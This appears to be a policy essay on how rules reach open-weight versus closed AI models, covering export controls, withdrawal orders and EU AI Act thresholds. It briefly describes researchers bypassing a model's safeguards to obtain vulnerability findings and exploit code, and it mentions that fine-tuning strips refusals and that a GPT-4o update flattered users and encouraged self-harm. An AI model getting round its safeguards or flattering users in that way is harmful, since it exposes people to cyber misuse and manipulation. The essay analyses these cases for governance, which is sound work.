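# Rules that bind closed AI providers but cannot reach open-weight models

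## Open and closed models, and what a regulator can act on

Rules for artificial intelligence are often written for companies that run their models as a service on their own computers. Such a company can filter requests, watch for misuse, correct faults and switch the model off. Other developers publish the model as a file, which anyone can then download, alter and run. If a rule written for a service is applied to a published model, there may be nobody who can comply with it.

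OpenAI has released both closed and open models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two cases, reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they already had.

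The file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without an account or any contact with the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can make a model better at writing medical notes or handling a language the developer neglected, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

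### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can keep a model to themselves, release everything, or choose something in between. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, adapting a scheme by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. The table below follows theirs except for the last column. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's machines.

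| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Who can run a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly | The developer |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one application | The developer and its partners |
| API access (Claude 4) | Send requests from their own software | The developer and its partners |
| API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Adapt the model to their needs through the API | The developer and its partners |
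| Open-weight (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download the weights, run and alter them | Anyone with the hardware |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | The same, and study how the developer built the model, within the licence | Anyone with the hardware |
| Fully open | The same, with no restriction on use | Anyone with the hardware |

For a regulator, the large difference is between fine-tuning through an API and downloading the weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 does so on machines where OpenAI can monitor the work, refuse it or close the account. A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek R1 on its own servers needs no one's permission. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. The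 framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself.

Some developers release their weights gradually. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places gated release, in which approved parties receive the weights under contract, between closed and open release. Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, citing the risk of harmful use. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gave Z.AI a chance to stop. Theft or a leak could also turn a closed model into an open one without the developer choosing to release it, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

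Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software normally has a licence that places few restrictions on using or changing it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Meta's Llama models fall short of open source because they have a restrictive licence and come without training code.

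A developer can forbid certain uses of an open-weight model in its licence but has little means of enforcing those terms. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it. Downloads on Hugging Face have nevertheless shifted from models whose licences allow any use towards models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

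### Five stages and the people who act at each

A model is trained, released, distributed, modified and used. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, a different party may act at almost every stage.

OpenAI trained the model, so it controlled the data, the training methods and the testing. It also chose to release the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how other companies distributed it, with Hugging Face hosting the file for download and Microsoft offering the model through its Azure cloud. A host decides what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files and who can download them. It has more control than the word "open" suggests, because people who run models on their own machines still have to download them from somewhere. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes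 a new centralisation around the sites they download from.

The next group is downstream modifiers, who change a model and often upload the result for others. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification. Tse and colleagues observe that users with no technical skill do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a capable team can do it once and publish the altered version.

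Finally, open models can be used in several ways. An inference provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access, much as a closed developer would. A business that builds the model into a product decides which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users can also run the model themselves. A government, for example, can run gpt-oss on a classified network with no outside connection, without having any relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

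With a closed model, one company usually trains the model, decides on its release, and runs it directly or through a cloud partner, and any fine-tuning happens where the company can intervene. Different parties can still fill these roles. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats developer, deployer, fine-tuner and user as separate potential adversaries because each can defeat a different safeguard. A user can jailbreak the model with a crafted prompt, a deployer can lie about which model it is running, and a fine-tuner can undo the developer's training.

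### Three questions to put to any rule

Whether a rule takes hold depends on the stage at which it applies and on the answers to three questions:

1. Is there an identifiable party within the regulator's jurisdiction?
2. Does that party still control the model?
3. Can anyone see whether it complies?

A regulator can require a domestic company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, whether the company plans to publish the weights or keep them closed. The regulator knows whom to address and can demand the results, and the weights are still on the company's servers. The same applies to duties to filter hazardous material out of the training data, document the model, or guard the weights against theft until publication. These duties can bind an open developer because it can complete them while it still has the only copy.

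Such a duty may have to require different things of open developers. Tse and colleagues argue that an open developer should test what a well-resourced outsider could make the model do by fine-tuning it, and should set a lower threshold for dangerous ability, since no filter or account check will restrict the model's users. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models takes a broadly similar approach. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and encourages developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

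Verifying customers' identities, screening their requests and overseeing where they deploy the model all require the developer to control the interface between user and model. Tse and colleagues compared their framework with an earlier one, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and found that the earlier framework relied on these measures in its toolkit for models of intermediate risk. An open developer doesn't control the interface, even if it is easy to find and willing to help. A regulator could fine it for failing to take these measures, but the developer could avoid the fine only by not publishing the model, so a duty to take them would in effect restrict release.

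The developer of an open model can fulfil only part of several common duties. It can publish a corrected version of a faulty model but cannot make anyone install it. It can report the serious incidents it hears about, but it will hear about few. A company that runs a model as a service can meet a labelling duty by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to everything the model produces, but someone running open weights at home can skip that step. A legislator who wants such a duty to cover open models has to decide which part of it to require.

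Closed models are easier for a regulator to see into in some respects and harder in others. Anyone, including a regulator, can download an open-weight model and examine exactly what the developer released, whereas outsiders generally have to trust the operator of a closed service about which version is answering. But the weights don't show who is running the model or for what purpose. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, though it cautions that downloads are not the same as active use.

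### Three obstacles that are easy to confuse

Three different obstacles can keep a rule from reaching an open-weight model, and they call for different remedies. People often explain the failure only by saying that the model is open.

The obstacle inherent to open weights is that the developer loses control over copies. This affects a cooperative domestic developer as much as a hostile foreign one, and no change in the law can restore control after publication. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, the company could disable them for every customer in the world. With open weights, a regulator has to act before release or turn to someone other than the developer.

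A second obstacle is that the developer may be abroad, which is now common because Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones, and found that 70% of the derivatives newly published in February 2026 were built on Chinese models. But a US regulator also has difficulty reaching the developer of a closed service run from another country, and it can reach an American developer of open models as easily as any other American company. The remedies are agreements between governments, or pressure on domestic firms that distribute or use the foreign model.

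Sometimes, though, a rule fails because the people who wrote it left open models out. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, August 2026) reported that a scheme for voluntary government review of advanced models would exempt lower-cost open ones, although an American developer could have submitted such a model for review before publishing it. The EU AI Act has a narrower exemption. Article 53(2) generally exempts providers of models with a free and open-source licence from the duty to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the duty still applies to other open-weight models and to any model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. There may be good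 reasons for such exemptions, but they are choices that a legislature can reverse by amending a text.

All three obstacles can apply to a single model, such as a Chinese model that has a qualifying licence and was trained below the threshold. Removing the exemption would not change the developer's location or withdraw the copies already in circulation.

### Can the law bind anyone besides closed providers?

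Some argue that rules can bind only closed providers. Once weights are released, the people who hold them are too many, too scattered and too hard to identify for any rule to work, so stricter rules would mainly burden the companies that kept control of their models. Defenders of open weights accept much of the factual premise. In July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a statement against premature restrictions. The statement acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

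The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a duty to test before release can bind an open developer. It is more serious when limited to duties that continue after release. The main objection to that version is that the developer is not the only party worth regulating. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, holds that open weights "unbundle control" without abolishing it. His *Responsibility follows control* (2026) would put duties on each party for what it decides: developers for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Hosts can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse but not to a determined person. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to keep records and verify customers on a regulator's behalf.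 Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints.

Hardware requirements offer support to both sides. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, and anyone who cannot buy the machines has to rent them from a company that a regulator can find. Yet models with fewer than ten billion parameters, many of them small enough for a personal computer, account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much of the use that worries a regulator passes through an identifiable business. Download counts cannot settle this factual question, because a cloud company may download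 a model once and serve it to many customers, while an automated testing system may download the same file repeatedly without serving any user.

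## Withdrawal orders and export controls

A government that considers a model dangerous can order the developer to stop offering it. The order works if the developer still controls every place where the model runs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law in this way against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which switched off its two newest models worldwide within hours. Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek, which had published its model weights, had a much smaller effect.

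### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

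At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

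The letter left American citizens free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service, which resold the models, to cut off "all users in all regions", as LBC reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, so a foreign employee may be using it indirectly through an internal tool or an automated agent. A check at Anthropic's login page would miss that person.

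The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later tested other models on the single exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ability that caused the alarm was still available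 in other models after the order.

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he decided that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed switched off. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

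Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. An older model answers the blocked requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious bypasses. Both the classifier and the staged return relied on Anthropic's control of the running service.

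### Withdrawal when other people hold copies

Developers use the same control to fix their own mistakes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI released the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or know about the fault.

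OpenAI has no such procedure for the gpt-oss weights. It acknowledges in their documentation that it could not add protections or revoke access if someone fine-tuned the weights for harm.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 both as a hosted chatbot and as published weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Later that month the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data the chatbot collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

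Anyone in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face. Microsoft had also added R1 to its Azure cloud the day before the order, so customers could use the model without dealing with DeepSeek.

The Garante's order did not reach downloaded copies of R1, but this mattered less because the authority was mainly concerned with what DeepSeek did with the data users sent it. A person who runs R1 on a private machine sends DeepSeek nothing. The order addressed the flow of new data to China but did not settle whether the weights contained personal data from training. If the concern had been R1's capabilities, such as writing malicious software, blocking the app would not have removed them from downloaded copies.

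The Garante had also acted against ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then reopened the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and a question about age. The Garante could obtain these changes because OpenAI ran the product and wanted to return to the Italian market. DeepSeek denied that it was in that market, which created a jurisdictional obstacle. Even if the company had cooperated fully, it could not have removed R1 from other people's computers.

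### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Commerce had power over Anthropic in practice, but its legal authority was less clear. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS can also notify a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

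Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. The first, the model's weights, fits the law best because the weights are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users. The second is certain outputs, which the government might treat as technology because instructions for a cyberattack could be information needed to use a controlled item. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if the company's filters did not work. The third and broadest theory is that any use of the running model is an export.

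Most of the legal commentary is sceptical of the broadest theory. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

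Commerce could answer that using a model can transfer its abilities. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another on them, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

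Lutnick's choice of provisions caused a separate problem. One, section 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, yet he applied the restriction to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It gives Commerce a better argument about what it may control, but it does not make a user's prompt an export.

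Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted it a week later. Anthropic had obeyed within hours, although it objected to the decision. A company that has a known address and valuable business in the country, and could face criminal penalties, will usually comply first and argue afterwards, even if the order's legal basis is weak.

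### Why export law treats published weights differently

Export law covers a model's weights more naturally than its other parts, but a developer can take the weights outside that law by publishing them. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, including by posting on a public website. Harvard Law Review links the exclusion to the constitutional protection of free access to information, and suggests that Anthropic might have invoked it for Fable 5 because so many people used the model. The argument is much easier to make for an open-weight model because the public has the weights as well as the model's answers.

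The exclusion also has a practical basis, since requiring a licence for a file that foreigners can already download would burden law-abiding exporters without keeping the file from anyone. But BIS has made exceptions. The same section still controls some published encryption software and, since 2020, certain files posted online for making firearms. BIS could write a similar exception for weights. It would bind an American who wanted to upload a model, but it would not recover earlier copies, and the precedents are discouraging. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus's view that American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s generally failed.

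BIS applied the distinction to AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model to any country if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models of any size, as well as any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. A stronger open release anywhere in the world could therefore exempt more closed models.

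The rule controlled a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if a company privately trained an open-weight model further, bringing the total to 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have needed a licence to export the result only if its own training exceeded 5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the total.

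BIS reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. The Trump administration announced the rule's rescission in May 2025. Mayer Brown describes the rule as not being enforced, but either way the control on closed weights had no practical force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signalled opposition to export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

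China has proposed a different arrangement. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. On 16 October the government published a draft covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

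| Measure | Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Weights still unpublished | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Outside the control | Licence to export the largest closed models; developers free to publish | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | Licence for every foreign national | Licence for the two named models | Not at issue, since Anthropic had published neither |
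| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Outside the control | Licence for listed technologies, simplified for open-source exports | Exempt |

The Chinese draft would not restrict the kind of access that Lutnick's letter cut off. It would also let officials examine a listed model before its developer publishes the weights, which the 2025 American rule did not. Because China leads in open-weight models, this review could matter well beyond its borders. Neither country's measure covers weights that are already public.

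### Where export controls can still work

Khawam starts from the order against Anthropic to argue that export controls need the right chokepoints. An obvious candidate is the period before a model is published, but requiring a licence then would amount to deciding whether the model may be open at all. Just Security similarly objects that controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who receives one, and a model distributed on those terms is no longer open.

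In the United States, such a requirement would also raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and sets an especially high bar for prior restraints, meaning requirements to get official permission before publishing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. A government that wanted to stop an open release would therefore need a better procedure than sending a letter without an explanation.

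Export controls can also restrict what a developer needs. Advanced chips are physical goods, and restricting their sale can slow the training of an unreleased model. Uren expected the Trump administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled items without a licence. Listing a company could make its next model harder to build. It would not by itself forbid Americans to download models the company has already released, because the list restricts only what is supplied to the company. A ban on using those models would have to work through hosts, cloud companies and other domestic businesses.

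Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading and would focus instead on regulating its domestic use. The evidence supports their doubt about models that are already public, but it is weaker against hardware controls, which do not depend on recalling released model files.

### Mistaken orders and casual users

Commerce could act quickly against Anthropic partly because it skipped most of the usual checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Licence applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, objects that the US government had Fable 5 switched off within a day of a corporate complaint, even though the American and British governments had both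 reviewed the model before its release. Members of Congress had already questioned the new use of export powers in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The circumstances also raised suspicions of retaliation. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Kahn, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic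 or extreme caution about national security. The public record doesn't settle the question, and the motive is hard to establish when officials can act by private letter without giving reasons.

A mistaken withdrawal order cuts off everyone who gets the model through its developer. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and all of them lost it because of a dispute over one technique. A hospital or software company running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have lost access. The same independence that protects these users from a mistaken order also obstructs a justified one, and a legislature cannot keep the protection while removing the obstruction.

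Stopping the official distribution of an open model still deters many casual users. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a personal computer. An Italian who lost the app could run one of the much smaller, less capable versions that DeepSeek also published, or find another company that offered the full model. Both options took more effort than opening the app.

Determined users may adapt within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's earlier block on ChatGPT, using the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. Programmers are better than most people at getting round such blocks, so the study probably understates how long a block would hold back other people. It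 also concerned a closed service, whose users had to disguise their location, whereas someone who wants an open model can simply download it.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Controlling ease of use helps if the worry is that many people will cause harm with little thought or skill. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* holds that even ordinary use of open-weight models carries significant and foreseeable risks. Controlling ease of use helps much less against the foreign military-intelligence services that Lutnick's letter invoked, which have the staff and machines to run a downloaded model themselves.

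## What the EU AI Act asks of open and closed models

The orders against Anthropic and DeepSeek came after people had started using their models. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies from an earlier stage. It places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is one that can do many tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

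Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free, as long as the developer does it in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository, and treat the developer, not the repository, as the provider. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

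### What the open-source exemption removes

Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from three duties unless they pose systemic risk. The table is based on Articles 53 and 54 and, for Article 55, on the overview in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model below the systemic-risk level | Open-source model with systemic risk |
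|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office on request, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law, 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data, 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere, 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
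| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, 55(1)(a) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, 55(1)(b) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, 55(1)(c) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, 55(1)(d) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

An open-weight model whose licence does not qualify has the same duties as a closed one.

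The Commission justifies the exemption partly by transparency. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. The weights reveal little about the training data, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. Transparency is a weaker reason for exempting open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative.

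Below the systemic-risk level, Articles 53 to 55 do not require anyone to test a model, open or closed, for dangerous abilities. If the EU removed the open-source exemption, small open-source developers would have to write more documentation but still would not have to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon. The compute threshold for systemic risk therefore matters more for safety than the exemption does.

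### The two compute thresholds

The Commission classifies models mainly by training compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Under its working test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters typically reaches that level of compute. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10^24 operations, because its abilities are too narrow.

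A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that its model will pass it. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission can therefore learn of a large open model while its developer still has the only copy. The provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to safeguards such as a closed model's filters or an open model's trained refusals.

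A capable model can stay below the threshold if it is trained by distillation. The Commission counts the computing that generated private training data but not the computing that trained the original model. A developer could distill a model trained with 10^26 operations and report only 4 × 10^24 for its own.

Efficient training has a similar effect. DeepSeek reported that V3, the base of its R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission must also update the thresholds when technology or industry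 practice changes.

### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rules out licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbid redistribution, or require an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user threshold, which would disqualify them. The MIT licence for DeepSeek's R1 and the Apache 2.0 licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss contain none of these restrictions.

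The guidelines are less clear about terms that forbid harmful uses, which have become more common in the licences of downloaded models. They first allow only conditions about crediting the author and passing on the same terms, but later also allow safety terms that are proportionate and address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on developing weapons would probably be allowed, but a long acceptable-use policy that lets the developer decide what is improper might not be. Developers may also verify who is downloading the model, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

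Charging for the model ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It includes:

- free academic use combined with paid commercial use;
- compulsory support contracts;
- hosting the model only on the developer's own site, behind a payment or alongside advertisements;
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from them.

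Optional services don't count, so a developer can publish the weights freely and also sell a hosted version or premium tools. Many open-weight companies earn money this way.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^24. A substantial fine-tune of 10^21 operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 billion tokens, falls below that threshold by a factor of 2,000.

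| Original training (operations) | Modifier's training | One-third mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 | No new provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | New provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | New provider, systemic risk presumed |
| 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No new provider |

When a developer modifies an existing model, the Commission counts the compute used to train the original towards the new model's total. Adding 4.5 × 10^24 operations to the smaller model brings its total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. A developer can add 5 × 10^24 operations to the larger model, more than DeepSeek used to train V3, without becoming a provider.

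If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For the model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, this would lower the threshold by a factor of 60, though a fine-tune of 10^21 operations would still fall below it. Modifiers of exempt open-source models are more likely to lack the compute figure, because the original provider does not have to give them documentation.

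Modifiers who become providers are responsible only for their changes. For example, they have to document the modification and summarise the new training data, but not the original data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

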